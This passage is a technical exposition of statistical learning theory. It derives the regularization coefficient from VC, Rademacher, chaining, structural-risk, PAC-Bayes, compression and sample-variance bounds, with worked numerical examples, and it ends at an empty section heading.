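1. Suppose L(h) exceeds L_n(h) by more than ε for some h. On a second sample of n students, the average loss of that h is then more than L_n(h) + ε/2 with probability at least one half, provided that nε² is at least about 1.4. The chance of such an h is therefore at most twice the chance that, for some h, the second average exceeds the first by more than ε/2.
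2. Pair each student in the first sample with one in the second, and toss a fair coin for each pair to decide whether they change places. Since all the students come from the same distribution, this leaves every probability as it was.
3. Now hold the 2n students fixed, so that only the coins are random. The students determine a finite list of possible loss patterns before anyone tosses a coin, and the union bound applies to this list. For each pattern, Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability of at most exp(−nε²/8).

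The growth function S(m) is the largest number of different patterns of zero-one loss that the class can produce on m examples. The chance of failure is at most 2 S(2n) exp(−nε²/8), which gives λ = √(8 ln(2 S(2n)/δ)). The 2n appears because the proof uses a second sample of n examples, which nobody has to collect.

There are infinitely many real-valued exam thresholds between 0 and 100, but those between two neighbouring student averages make the same predictions, so m students allow at most m + 1 patterns of predictions. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 11.3, moderately more than the 7.6 for 101 whole-number thresholds, but λ rises from 1.95 to 9.5 and the margin from 0.062 to 0.30. Most of this increase comes from the constant in the formula, which is 8 instead of the 1/2 used for a finite class. This difference alone multiplies λ by four.

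Other versions of the argument also have large constants. Zhang states a theorem of David Pollard's for general losses. For losses between 0 and 1, its exponent contains nε²/128 where Hoeffding's inequality has 2nε², which makes λ sixteen times as large for the same count. In Maurer and Pontil's bounds, the factor multiplying the logarithm under the square root is 2 for a finite class and 18 for an infinite one, so λ triples.

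The growth function is hard to calculate exactly for most classes, but a single number, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, bounds it. A class shatters a set of examples if it can produce every possible labelling of them. Its VC dimension, V, is the size of the largest set it shatters. The thresholds have V = 1, because no threshold passes the weaker of two students and fails the stronger. Hyperplanes in d dimensions have V = d + 1. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, S(m) is at most (em/V)^V when m ≥ V. The number of patterns can double with each new example until m reaches V, but after that it grows no faster than a power of m.

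The logarithm of S(2n) is therefore at most V ln(2en/V), again a dimension times a logarithm of n. For the lecturer's hyperplanes in five-dimensional space, V is 6. With 1,000 students, λ is about 19 and the margin is 0.60. Even if the chosen hyperplane makes no mistakes on the records, the certificate only bounds its true risk by 0.60, which is useless because a fair coin has a true risk of 0.5.

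VC dimension often grows with the number of parameters, but not always. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, derives a VC dimension of order p log p for neural networks that have p parameters and whose units output only a sign. The rules that predict a pass when sin(ax) is positive have only one parameter, a, but their VC dimension is infinite. When V is infinite, S(2n) is 2^(2n) for every n, so ln S(2n) grows in proportion to n and the margin does not shrink as n increases. No method can learn such a class under every distribution.

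### Rademacher complexity and chaining

The growth function treats two patterns that differ on a single student as entirely separate. Rademacher complexity takes account of how much they overlap. Give each training example z_i a random sign σ_i, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and find the hypothesis whose losses correlate best with the signs. The Rademacher complexity of the class is the average result,

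Rad = E[ sup over h in H of (1/n) Σ σ_i ℓ(h, z_i) ],

where ℓ(h, z_i) is the loss of h on z_i and the average is over both samples and signs. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, describe it as the extent to which some function in the class can correlate with noise. Definitions differ by a factor of two and by an absolute value around the sum. In the form used here, their argument shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

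L(h) ≤ L_n(h) + 2 Rad + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The proof again compares the sample with an imaginary second sample, but this time it keeps the maximum over all hypotheses instead of replacing it with a sum.

A class of 1,000 copies of one coin has only one distinct hypothesis, and its average correlation with random signs is zero. At n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the Rademacher margin is therefore 0.039, the same as Hoeffding's margin for a single hypothesis, while the union bound gives 0.070. For 1,000 independent coins, Rad is about 0.051 and the margin is 0.141, twice what the union bound gives. The Rademacher bound is thus tighter than the union bound for copies but looser for independent hypotheses.

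Rad can also stay constant while a class grows. If we add every weighted average of its members' losses, the number of hypotheses becomes infinite, but Rad is unchanged because no weighted average correlates with the signs better than the best of the losses it combines.

Bartlett and Mendelson show that one sample and one draw of the signs are enough to estimate the complexity accurately. But computing the estimate requires finding the hypothesis in the whole class that correlates best with the signs, which is usually a hard optimization problem for the classes people use in practice.

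When Rad is too hard to compute, covering numbers at several precisions can bound it from above. Richard Dudley introduced this technique, called chaining, in 1967. Nelson (2016), in *Chaining methods continued*, points out that chaining uses only one property of the random variables: the closer two hypotheses are, the less likely their variables are to differ much. If the losses of two hypotheses differ by about ε, the difference between their gaps is typically of order ε/√n rather than 1/√n.

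*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) gives a computer-checked proof that uses nets at precisions that halve each time and links every hypothesis to its nearest neighbour in each net. Each hypothesis is then the sum of a coarse approximation, a chain of corrections and a small remainder. Each level has finitely many corrections, so a bound for finite classes limits the largest correction. The level at precision ε adds a term of order ε√(ln N(ε, H)/n) to the bound, and as the levels become finer, the decrease in ε outweighs the growth of the logarithm.

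For the unit ball, ε√(ln N(ε, H)) is at most 0.67√d at precision 1/2, 0.39√d at 1/4 and 0.22√d at 1/8. A single net at precision 1/n instead applies the count for the finest level, √(d ln(3n)), at full weight. Adding up the levels gives an integral, which *Maximum Margin Multiclass Nearest Neighbors* (2014) states with explicit constants:

Rad ≤ inf over α > 0 of [4α + 12 ∫ √(ln N(t, H)/n) dt], with the integral running from α upwards.

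For the unit ball with c = 1, the integral remains finite as α goes to zero, and the bound on Rad is about 17√(d/n), which no longer has the factor ln n. Bartlett and Mendelson use the same method with a covering bound by David Haussler to obtain a margin of order √(V/n) for classifiers, without the logarithm in the older VC bounds.

Chaining improves the rate, but with these constants its margin of 17√(d/n) is larger than the single net's at any practical sample size. At n = 10,000, the single net at precision 1/n has a margin of about 2.3√(d/n). The logarithm in that margin grows so slowly that n would need about 250 digits before the chaining margin became smaller. Chaining is useful for understanding how a class behaves as n and d grow, but the single net may be better for choosing an actual value of λ.

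In much richer classes, the coefficient grows as a power of n even with chaining. *Maximum Margin Multiclass Nearest Neighbors* treats functions that change at a limited rate over a D-dimensional space. The log covering number of this class grows roughly like (1/ε)^D instead of d ln(1/ε), and the resulting bound on Rad shrinks only like n^(−1/(D+1)). In five dimensions, halving the bound takes 64 times as many examples, and λ in the √n convention grows like the cube root of n.

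### The price of confidence and the price of dimension

The size of the class and the confidence parameter enter the covering bound through the same sum, ln N + ln(1/δ). If the log covering number is d ln n, each additional weight adds about 9.2 to this sum at n = 10,000. Tightening δ from 0.05 to one in a million makes the failure probability 50,000 times smaller and adds ln(50,000), or about 10.8, which is only slightly more than the effect of one extra weight.

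These are the coefficients from λ = √((d ln n + ln(1/δ))/2):

| Number of weights d | λ at δ = 0.05 | λ at δ = 0.000001 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one hypothesis) | 1.22 | 2.63 | 115% |
| 1 | 2.47 | 3.39 | 37% |
| 10 | 6.90 | 7.28 | 6% |
| 100 | 21.49 | 21.62 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 67.87 | 67.91 | 0.06% |

The Rademacher bound has separate terms for the complexity of the class and for confidence. The confidence term is the same for every class, however many weights the model has. At n = 10,000, it rises from 0.012 to 0.026 over this range of δ.

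Yabe and Maehara remark that the theory lets the user control λ through δ. This is true for a single hypothesis, but with a hundred weights, changing δ barely affects λ. Even a user who accepts a bound that fails half the time still gets a λ of 21.47. If that value penalizes too heavily, only using fewer hypotheses or counting them less wastefully can reduce it.

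## Smaller penalties for favoured hypotheses: structural risk minimization and PAC-Bayes

The union bound gives λ = √(ln(K/δ)/2) because each of the K hypotheses gets the same share, δ/K, of the allowed failure probability. The proof also works with unequal shares, and a hypothesis with a large share keeps a small penalty however large the class is.

### Unequal shares of δ

Before opening the records, the lecturer gives every hypothesis a weight w(h) ≥ 0, and the weights add up to at most 1. Hypothesis h may then fail with probability w(h)δ. With this share in place of δ/K, the earlier derivation shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

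L(h) ≤ L_n(h) + √((ln(1/w(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

Seldin calls δ a "confidence budget" that the user distributes among the hypotheses. If all K hypotheses get equal weight 1/K, then ln(1/w(h)) is ln K again, but otherwise K does not appear. In the √n convention, the regularizer is r(h) = √(ln(1/w(h)) + ln(1/δ)) and λ is 1/√2, or about 0.71, for every class, even a countably infinite one.

Take the list of a million rules that includes the 101 exam thresholds, with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. The lecturer could give all the rules equal weight, or could give half of the budget to the thresholds and half to everything else. Suppose the threshold of 55 has an empirical risk of 0.14 and the best of the other rules has 0.12:

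| | Equal weights | Half the budget for thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of each threshold | 1/1,000,000 | 1/202 |
| Margin for a threshold | 0.092 | 0.064 |
| Margin for any other rule | 0.092 | 0.094 |
| Certificate for the threshold of 55 | 0.232 | 0.204 |
| Certificate for the best other rule | 0.212 | 0.214 |
| Chosen rule | the other rule | the threshold |

With the second weighting, the margin for thresholds is 0.064, close to the 0.062 they would have in a class of their own, and the margin for the other rules grows by only 0.002. Another rule now has to make at least 30 fewer errors than a threshold to be chosen over it. If the list grew to 10¹⁸ rules, the margin for thresholds would still be 0.064, while the margin for the others would rise to 0.150.

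No weighting can favour every hypothesis. Over a class of K hypotheses, the average of ln(1/w(h)) is at least ln K, and only equal weights reach that minimum. Unequal weights therefore help only if they favour the good hypotheses.

An infinite list of hypotheses needs weights that shrink along it, and the margins depend on how fast they shrink. Seldin recommends a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)) for the k-th hypothesis when there is no prior knowledge, because the logarithm of the inverse weight is then only about twice what it would be with equal weights on the first k. With 1,000 students, this gives the thousandth hypothesis a margin of 0.092, compared with 0.59 under weights of 2^(−k).

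Seldin's example of an infinite class is the set of binary decision trees of every depth. He counts 2^(2^d) trees of depth d, gives them a total weight of 2^(−(d+1)), and divides it equally among them. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.063 at depth 2, 0.12 at depth 5 and 0.60 at depth 10. The bound is therefore useful for shallow trees even though the class has no maximum depth.

### Structural risk minimization

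A continuous class has too many hypotheses for individual weights, but the lecturer can weight whole subclasses. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed this in 1974 under the name structural risk minimization. The user fixes a sequence of classes H₁ ⊂ H₂ ⊂ …, each with a finite VC dimension V_k, and gives class k a weight w(k). Each class has its own uniform bound, which may fail with probability w(k)δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, all these bounds hold together, and the gap between true and empirical risk in class k is at most a penalty pen(k) of order

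√((V_k − ln w(k) − ln δ)/n).

The method minimizes L_n(h) + pen(k), using the smallest penalty among the classes that contain h. The argument that gave the excess-risk inequality then yields

L(ĥ) ≤ min over k and h in H_k of [L(h) + 2 pen(k)].

The penalty on the right-hand side depends on the class containing the competitor h, so adding more complex classes to the end of the sequence doesn't loosen the bound for h. If the best hypothesis lies in H₃, the guarantee depends on V₃ and w(3), and the user doesn't need to know which class contains it.

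Bartlett and colleagues quantify the effect of not knowing in advance which class to use. Their bound on expected excess risk, measured against the best possible rule, is √(1/n) plus the minimum over k of the sum of three terms: √((V_k ln(2n) + ln 4)/n), the excess risk of the best rule in class k, and √(2 ln k/n), which accounts for the search among classes. For the tenth class, with a VC dimension of 10 and n = 10,000, the first term is 0.100 and the search term is 0.021.

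The constants can still make the method too cautious. The lecturer's thresholds on the average grade are a subset of the hyperplanes in five dimensions, so the two classes form a sequence with VC dimensions 1 and 6. With equal weights, 1,000 students and the growth-function bound, the penalties are 0.31 and 0.60. If the best threshold has an empirical risk of 0.14, its penalized sum is 0.45, and no hyperplane outside the first class can have a lower sum, even if it makes no errors. The method could choose an error-free hyperplane over that threshold only with about 5,800 students or more.

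### An argument for trading fit for simplicity

Sterkenburg argues that this theory justifies a preference for simple rules, without assuming that the truth is simple. In his argument, a user who wants to work with a class too rich for empirical risk minimization should want two guarantees: a certificate for the chosen rule, and a risk close to that of the best rule in the class. The user should therefore divide the class into simpler subclasses and trade fit against their VC dimension, because there is no other way to get both guarantees.

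Sterkenburg uses a theorem about a weaker kind of learning to support the claim that the trade is necessary. In this kind of learning, the required sample size may depend on the competitor h but not on the distribution. Structural risk minimization achieves this for any countable union of classes with finite VC dimension, but empirical risk minimization fails whenever the VC dimension of the whole class is infinite. To prove that it fails, Sterkenburg takes 2n inputs that the class can label in every way and a distribution that labels each as h does with probability 2/3. For large n, with probability above 1/45, at least n/8 of the training examples are inputs that occur once and have a different label from the one h gives. Empirical risk minimization copies these labels, so its true risk exceeds that of h by at least 1/48, however large the sample. Sterkenburg admits that this rules out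 only one rival method, and that cross-validation might offer similar guarantees without an explicit penalty.

He also concedes that the guarantees are relative to the chosen sequence of classes. Dividing the same class differently gives equally valid guarantees that favour other hypotheses, and the theory provides no way to determine which division is better. His example is a choice between linear and quadratic separators of points in a plane, to which he assigns VC dimensions of 4 and 5. Without a split, the error term is of order √((5 − ln δ)/n) for every separator. If the user splits off the linear separators and gives both classes a weight of 1/2, the 5 becomes 4 + ln 2 for the linear class and 5 + ln 2 for the quadratic one.

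At δ = 0.05, the split therefore lowers the error term by 2 percent if a linear separator is best and raises it by 4 percent otherwise. That is a poor bargain unless the user has some reason to expect a linear separator. (By the d + 1 rule, lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, not 4, which raises the gain to 9 percent.)

Sterkenburg replies that the odds are much better with larger classes. With 100 nested classes of VC dimension 1 to 100 and equal weights, the error term for the 25th class is 44 percent below that of the undivided class, and the term for the last class is only 2 percent above it. The split improves the guarantee for 95 of the 100 classes. An unlucky user loses little and will usually notice, because either the empirical risk is high or the method picks a class far along the sequence. Sterkenburg advises such a user to start over with a new sequence. I think this is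 right, but a second sequence drawn up after looking at the records needs either fresh records or a share of δ set aside in advance.

### PAC-Bayes: weights for a continuous class

Structural risk minimization gives every hypothesis in a subclass the same penalty. PAC-Bayes bounds allow finer distinctions in a continuous class by using a distribution over hypotheses instead of a single one. The name combines "probably approximately correct", a standard term for such guarantees, with the Bayesian idea of a prior. The user fixes a prior distribution π over H before seeing the data. After seeing the data, the user chooses any distribution ρ over H and draws a new hypothesis from it for each prediction.

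The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ρ‖π), which is the average of ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) under ρ, replaces ln K. It is zero if ρ = π, when the data have had no influence. If ρ puts everything on one hypothesis h in a countable class, it is ln(1/π(h)), the same penalty as in the weighted union bound. Seldin compares a VC bound to a buffet where guests pay at the entrance, and PAC-Bayes to a restaurant where they pay for what they took.

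One of the bounds in his textbook has a trade-off parameter τ (he writes λ). For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, all distributions ρ and all τ between 0 and 2 satisfy

E_ρ[L(h)] ≤ E_ρ[L_n(h)]/(1 − τ/2) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ))/(τ(1 − τ/2)n),

where E_ρ is the average over hypotheses drawn from ρ.

For a fixed τ, minimizing the right side is the same as minimizing E_ρ[L_n(h)] + KL(ρ‖π)/(τn), so the weight on the divergence is 1/(τn), whatever the size of the class. Increasing τ lets ρ move further from the prior to fit the data, but it also increases the factor 1/(1 − τ/2) that multiplies the empirical risk. The best ρ for a given τ is proportional to π(h)exp(−τnL_n(h)), so every extra training error divides a hypothesis's probability by e^τ. Because the bound holds for all τ at once, the user may tune τ on the same data without weakening the bound, and Seldin alternates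 between improving ρ and improving τ.

Suppose the prior is uniform over all real thresholds from 0 to 100, and for each new student the lecturer draws a threshold at random between 53 and 57. The divergence is ln(100/4), or 3.2. If these thresholds have an average empirical risk of 0.14 on 1,000 students, the bound at δ = 0.05 is 0.36 for τ = 0.05, 0.30 for τ = 1, and 0.205 at the best value, τ = 0.32. That nearly matches the certificate of 0.202 for 101 whole-number thresholds, even though the class of real thresholds is uncountable. A looser form of the bound has the margin √((KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)), which is 0.072 here, compared with the VC margin of 0.30 for the same class.

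The guarantee covers the randomized rule, not the threshold of 55 itself. As the interval around 55 shrinks, the divergence grows without limit, so in a continuous class some randomness has to remain.

The proof avoids the union bound by using an inequality that holds for every ρ on every sample. For any function f, the average of f(h) under ρ is at most KL(ρ‖π) plus the logarithm of the average of e^{f(h)} under π. The only random quantity left to control is the average under π. By Markov's inequality, it is below 1/δ times its mean with probability at least 1 − δ. Seldin takes f to be n times the divergence between two coins with biases L_n(h) and L(h). The mean is then at most 2√n, which explains the logarithm in the bound. This last step requires the prior to be independent of the sample.

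### Code lengths as weights for large neural networks

For a neural network, a natural way to choose the weight w(h) is by the length of the file that describes the network. Suppose a code describes hypothesis h in ℓ(h) bits, and no codeword is the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, the weights w(h) = 2^(−ℓ(h)) then add up to at most 1. Each bit adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to ln(1/w(h)), and the number of parameters matters only if it makes the file longer. A margin of 0.1 requires about 35 examples per bit.

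Sterkenburg points out that a rule's description length depends on the language used, and another language would favour other rules. A short description therefore does not show that a rule is simple in itself. The bound holds for any language, provided we choose it before seeing the data.

Early certificates of this kind covered image classifiers, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) recounts their history. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy minimized a PAC-Bayes bound directly and obtained a non-vacuous certificate, meaning one better than the trivial limit, for a randomized three-layer network that classifies handwritten digits. Zhou and colleagues then used ordinary compression software to certify MobileNet, which was trained on more than 1.2 million images. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) credits Lotfi and colleagues with extending the bounds in 2024 to the real-valued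 losses that language models use.

Language models made the problem harder because they have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, therefore count tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of documents. They measure the loss in nats per token, on which scale uniform guessing among 50,000 tokens scores about 11. Let C be the code length in nats, plus a small confidence term, divided by the number of training tokens. Their bound on the gap is

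C ln M + Σ√C + √(2C) + Q,

where M is the size of the vocabulary, Σ measures the variation of the loss, and Q is the rise in training loss when the model stores its parameters in fewer bits. For a typical model with 3 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, C is about 1/9 and the gap is about 1.8 nats. With a training loss of about 2, the certificate is roughly 3.8, far below 11.

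Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on the Pythia models, from 70 million parameters upwards, with 4 bits per parameter and δ = 0.01. They left out the largest, with 12 billion parameters, because it failed to compress properly. The bound improved with model size, but only through Σ and Q. The largest term, C ln M, stayed the same because the number of tokens grew in step with the number of parameters. The guarantee covers only new next tokens after the contexts in the training data, not whole new documents.

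A shorter code shrinks the largest term. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) encode the training process instead of the parameters. A student model proposes training samples from its own distribution, and a teacher model trained on real data selects among them. The code records only the selections, which take few bits when the two models' distributions are similar. This is enough to rebuild the student exactly.

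At 20 tokens per parameter, this takes about 1 bit per parameter. C ln M and √(2C) then add up to about 0.6 nats by the formula above, compared with 2.0 at 4 bits per parameter. For language models of up to about a billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues obtained tighter bounds than an idealized 4-bit compression with no loss of accuracy would give. When they held the data at 2 billion tokens and enlarged the model, the bound improved. When they trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass and then worsened, because the code kept getting longer.

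*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* objects that such certificates apply to the compressed model and may not hold for the original. The same objection applies to requential coding, since its certificate covers the student and not the teacher.

### Weights that precede the data

All these bounds need weights that do not depend on the sample. Otherwise a user could find a rule that fits the sample perfectly, give it a weight of 1, and claim the margin of a single hypothesis. Sterkenburg discusses a version of this trick in which someone sees the sample and then adds a class containing only that rule to the sequence. The guarantee does not cover the added class, because nobody could have named the rule in advance.

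Weights chosen without knowing which hypotheses will do well may favour the wrong ones. For a short list this does little harm, because the bound depends only on the logarithm of the weight. If the lecturer had given the 101 thresholds a billionth of the budget, their margin would be 0.119 instead of 0.062. In a large model the penalty adds up over the parameters. With a Gaussian prior and a ρ of the same width, each parameter that ends up one standard deviation from its prior centre adds 1/2 to the divergence. A million such parameters add 500,000, which makes the bound useless at 60,000 examples.

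*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) describes the same problem for prompts, the instructions given to a language model. With equal weights on all 20-token prompts from a vocabulary of 50,000, the margin at 100 examples and δ = 0.05 is above 1. If the weights come instead from a language model that gives each token of the chosen prompt a probability of 1/20, the margin is 0.56.

The weights on hypotheses can also come from other data. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) starts from a pre-trained model and penalizes only the compressed change that further training makes. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) penalizes only a small set of parameters added to a frozen model. Neither approach has to set aside part of the sample to choose the prior, but both require that the prior was chosen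 without using the sample.

If no such data exist, part of the sample can be used instead. In one of Seldin's constructions, the user trains m hypotheses on r examples each and tests each hypothesis on the remaining n − r. The prior gives the hypotheses equal weight, and n − r replaces n in the bound. With 1,000 records and 100 hypotheses trained on 100 records each, the looser margin is at most 0.081, no matter how rich the class the hypotheses came from.

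Using data to choose the prior leaves a smaller sample for the bound. If half the data goes to the prior, the margin shrinks only if KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) falls by more than half. For the thresholds between 53 and 57, this split would raise the margin from 0.072 to 0.082 even with a perfect prior. For a model whose divergence fell from 200 to 20, the margin at n = 1,000 would drop from 0.32 to 0.16.

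## A worked case: penalizing the variance of the loss

Structural risk minimization and PAC-Bayes need weights chosen before seeing the data, but a penalty on the variance of the loss doesn't, because the sample shows how much each hypothesis's loss varies from one example to the next. Maurer and Pontil started with the inequality for a single hypothesis, derived a coefficient and a theorem on excess risk, and ran a simulation, so the theoretical λ can be compared with the λ they actually used.

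### A margin that depends on the variance

Hoeffding's inequality gives every hypothesis the same margin, whether its loss swings between 0 and 1 or hardly moves. But the average of nearly constant losses is a much more accurate estimate than the average of erratic ones. Bennett's inequality uses this. If V is the variance of the loss of h on a new example, then with probability at least 1 − δ

L(h) ≤ L_n(h) + √(2V ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/(3n).

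The square-root term is 2√V times Hoeffding's margin, and this factor never exceeds one because √V is at most 1/2. The last term shrinks like 1/n and is 0.001 for n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05.

The drawback is that V is as unknown as L(h). Maurer and Pontil replace it with the sample variance V_n, the usual estimate with n − 1 in the denominator. They prove that the sample standard deviation falls short of the true one by more than √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)) with probability at most δ. Spending half of δ on this inequality and half on Bennett's gives a bound that contains nothing unknown on its right side:

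L(h) ≤ L_n(h) + √(2V_n ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The factor 7/3 is the 1/3 from Bennett's inequality plus 2 for the possible error in the standard deviation. Such results are called empirical Bernstein bounds, and Seldin teaches them alongside Hoeffding's inequality.

For the exam threshold of 55, with 140 errors in 1,000, the square-root term is 0.030 and the last term is 0.009, so the margin is 0.038, just below Hoeffding's 0.039. A rule with only 10 errors in 1,000 gets a margin of 0.017, less than half of Hoeffding's. The new bound is therefore noticeably tighter than Hoeffding's when the variance is small or the sample is large enough to make the last term negligible.

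### From one hypothesis to a class

For K hypotheses, the union bound replaces δ with δ/K. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in the class satisfies

L(h) ≤ L_n(h) + √(2V_n(h) ln(2K/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2K/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

In the √n convention, the regularizer is r(h) = √V_n(h), the coefficient is λ = √(2 ln(2K/δ)), and β is the last term. The coefficient λ, which grows with the class size K, now multiplies a quantity that differs between hypotheses, so the class size can affect which hypothesis the method picks.

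For infinite classes, Maurer and Pontil use a covering number measured on 2n examples at precision 1/n, and write M(n) for ten times that number. For n ≥ 16, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

L(h) ≤ L_n(h) + √(18V_n(h) ln(M(n)/δ)/n) + 15 ln(M(n)/δ)/(n − 1).

The constant is 18 instead of 2 because the proof uses an imaginary second sample. In the proof for zero-one loss, exchanging examples between the two samples changes only the averages, but here it also changes the variances and hence the margins. The proof therefore compares both samples with a level in between that depends only on the combined 2n examples, so exchanges don't affect it. Sampling error then enters three times: in the margin itself, in the average of the second sample, and in the average of the first. Each adds √2 to the coefficient of √(V_n ln(M(n)/δ)/n), for a total of 3√2 = √18. M(n) contains a factor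 of ten because five inequalities can fail for each hypothesis in the cover, and the step to a second sample doubles the total.

### Sample variance penalization

Maurer and Pontil propose to minimize the part of the bound that varies between hypotheses,

L_n(h) + λ√(V_n(h)/n),

and call the method sample variance penalization. Their main theorem sets λ = √(18 ln(3M(n)/δ)). With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk is then at most

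√(32V* ln(3M(n)/δ)/n) + 22 ln(3M(n)/δ)/(n − 1),

where V* is the variance of the loss of the best hypothesis, h*.

The proof applies the earlier excess-risk argument to the covering bound, with δ/3 in place of δ. It then uses Bennett's inequality to replace L_n(h*) with L(h*), and the inequality for the standard deviation to replace √V_n(h*) with √V*. The coefficients of the square-root terms add up to √18 + √2 = √32. The constants in the remaining terms are 15, 6 and 1/3, and Maurer and Pontil round their sum up to 22.

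The theorem doesn't assume convexity or any condition linking variance to risk. The logarithm of the covering number still appears in both terms, but in the slower one it multiplies only the variance at h*. If some best hypothesis has zero variance, that term vanishes and the excess risk of a finite class falls like 1/n.

With the constants for a finite class of K hypotheses, the same proof gives λ = √(2 ln(6K/δ)), which is 4.69 for 500 hypotheses at δ = 0.05. Maurer and Pontil use this form for sample compression, a scheme that trains one hypothesis on each subset of d examples, tests it on the remaining examples and keeps the best hypothesis. With d = 5 and 1,000 examples, there are about 8 trillion subsets, each giving one hypothesis, but λ rises only to 8.3.

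Variance penalization does not change which exam threshold is chosen. If a rule errs on a fraction p of the students, its sample variance is almost exactly p(1 − p), which rises with p up to one half. As long as every rule errs on fewer than half the students, the penalized sum ranks the rules in the same order as the empirical risk, whatever the value of λ. The method can change the choice only when the loss takes more than two values, as squared error and logistic loss do.

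### Two hypotheses

Maurer and Pontil's example of a gain over empirical risk minimization uses a class with two members. The first has a loss of exactly 1/2 on every example, and the second has a loss of 0 or 1 with mean 1/2 + ε. The first has the lower risk and zero variance, so the theorem implies that the excess risk of variance penalization falls like 1/n.

Empirical risk minimization picks the second hypothesis whenever its average loss on the sample is below 1/2. For n ≥ 1/ε², the probability of this is at least exp(−8nε²). If ε = 1/√n, the method therefore has an excess risk of 1/√n with probability at least e⁻⁸, however large n is. Under the normal approximation, this probability is about 2 percent. So no guarantee for empirical risk minimization that covers all values of ε at high confidence can shrink faster than 1/√n.

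With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, empirical risk minimization picks the worse hypothesis in about a quarter of samples. The finite-class formula for two hypotheses gives λ = 2.96 at δ = 0.05. With this λ, the second hypothesis needs an average loss below about 0.453 to be selected, which happens in roughly one sample in 5,000.

The comparison uses the hardest ε at each sample size n. For any fixed ε, the chance that empirical risk minimization errs falls exponentially with n, so the advantage of penalizing variance disappears on a single problem with plenty of data.

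Maurer and Pontil also note that their method does worse when better hypotheses have larger variances, though they find this situation somewhat unnatural. Suppose the second hypothesis instead has a mean loss of 0.3, which is 0.2 lower than that of the constant hypothesis. At n = 1,000 and typical values of the averages, the method still picks the constant hypothesis if λ is above 13.8. Under the covering theorem, λ is 15.1 for a class of 500 hypotheses, even if the other 498 are far worse than these two.

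### The simulation with 500 hypotheses

Maurer and Pontil tested the method on random problems with 500 hypotheses each. Hypothesis k has a loss of a_k + b_k or a_k − b_k with equal probability, independently of the others, so its true risk is a_k and the standard deviation of its loss is b_k. They drew each a_k uniformly from 1/4 to 3/4 and each b_k uniformly from 0 to 1/4. They averaged the results over 10,000 such problems for samples of 10 to 500 examples.

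Variance penalization with λ = 2.5 had a consistently lower excess risk than empirical risk minimization. The paper describes the difference as small compared with the risk of the best hypothesis, which was around 1/4. It gives no reason for choosing 2.5 and tests no other value except zero.

Their own bounds prescribe much more. The other coefficients in this table are new calculations from their formulas and from the design of the simulation, not results that they report:

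| Source of λ | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Covering theorem, with a covering number of 500 | 15.1 | 13.6 |
| Finite-class bound | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| Exact quantile for 500 independent standard normals | 3.71 | 2.99 |
| Value in the simulation | 2.5 | 2.5 |

No confidence level leads to 2.5. Even as δ approaches 1, where the bound promises nothing, the finite-class formula gives 3.72.

The third row approximates the smallest valid coefficient when β = 0. Unless the sample is small, √n(L(h) − L_n(h)) divided by the standard deviation is approximately standard normal, and the 500 variables are independent. The smallest valid λ is then the (1 − δ) quantile of their maximum.

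At δ = 0.5, the level at which Yabe and Maehara later reran the simulation, the finite-class value exceeds 2.5 by 1.40, and this excess has two sources. The first is looseness in the formula, which accounts for 0.91, the difference between 3.90 and the exact median of 2.99. About 0.63 of this arises because the bound on the tail of a single hypothesis is several times the normal tail. Estimating the variance adds 0.18, and the union bound adds 0.10. The remaining 0.49, the difference between 2.99 and 2.5, comes from the uniform requirement itself, so no sharper inequality could remove it at β = 0.

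A coefficient of 2.5 is well below that requirement. With β = 0, on average about three of the 500 hypotheses have a true risk above their penalized sum, and the bound holds for all 500 in only about 4 percent of samples. The method still selected better hypotheses than empirical risk minimization did, which is consistent with the surplus inequality.

When n is small, a certificate needs β. With 10 examples, a hypothesis has the lower of its two losses on every example with probability 1/1,024. Its sample variance is then zero, so the variance penalty is zero for any λ and cannot cover the gap. In 39 percent of samples, this happens to at least one of 500 hypotheses. The last term of the finite-class bound covers such cases, but at δ = 0.05 and n = 10 that term is 2.6, far above the largest possible loss.

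By n = 500, β has fallen to 0.046, which is still more than four standard errors for even the most variable hypothesis. With λ = 0, β alone would cover all 500 gaps in over 99 percent of samples. The bound therefore accounts for the same gaps twice, through β and through λ, but only λ affects which hypothesis is chosen.

With 500 examples, the penalty on a hypothesis whose loss has a standard deviation of 0.25 is 0.028 at λ = 2.5, 0.050 at λ = 4.45 and 0.17 at λ = 15.1. For comparison, the true risks span a range of 0.5. With 10 examples, the penalties are 0.20, 0.35 and 1.19, so at the highest coefficient the method would choose almost entirely by variance. The theorem does not guarantee a good choice at that coefficient either. Even with V* = 0 and n = 500, its bound on the excess risk is 0.56, which is above the simulation's maximum possible excess risk of 0.5.

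### A thousand dimensions

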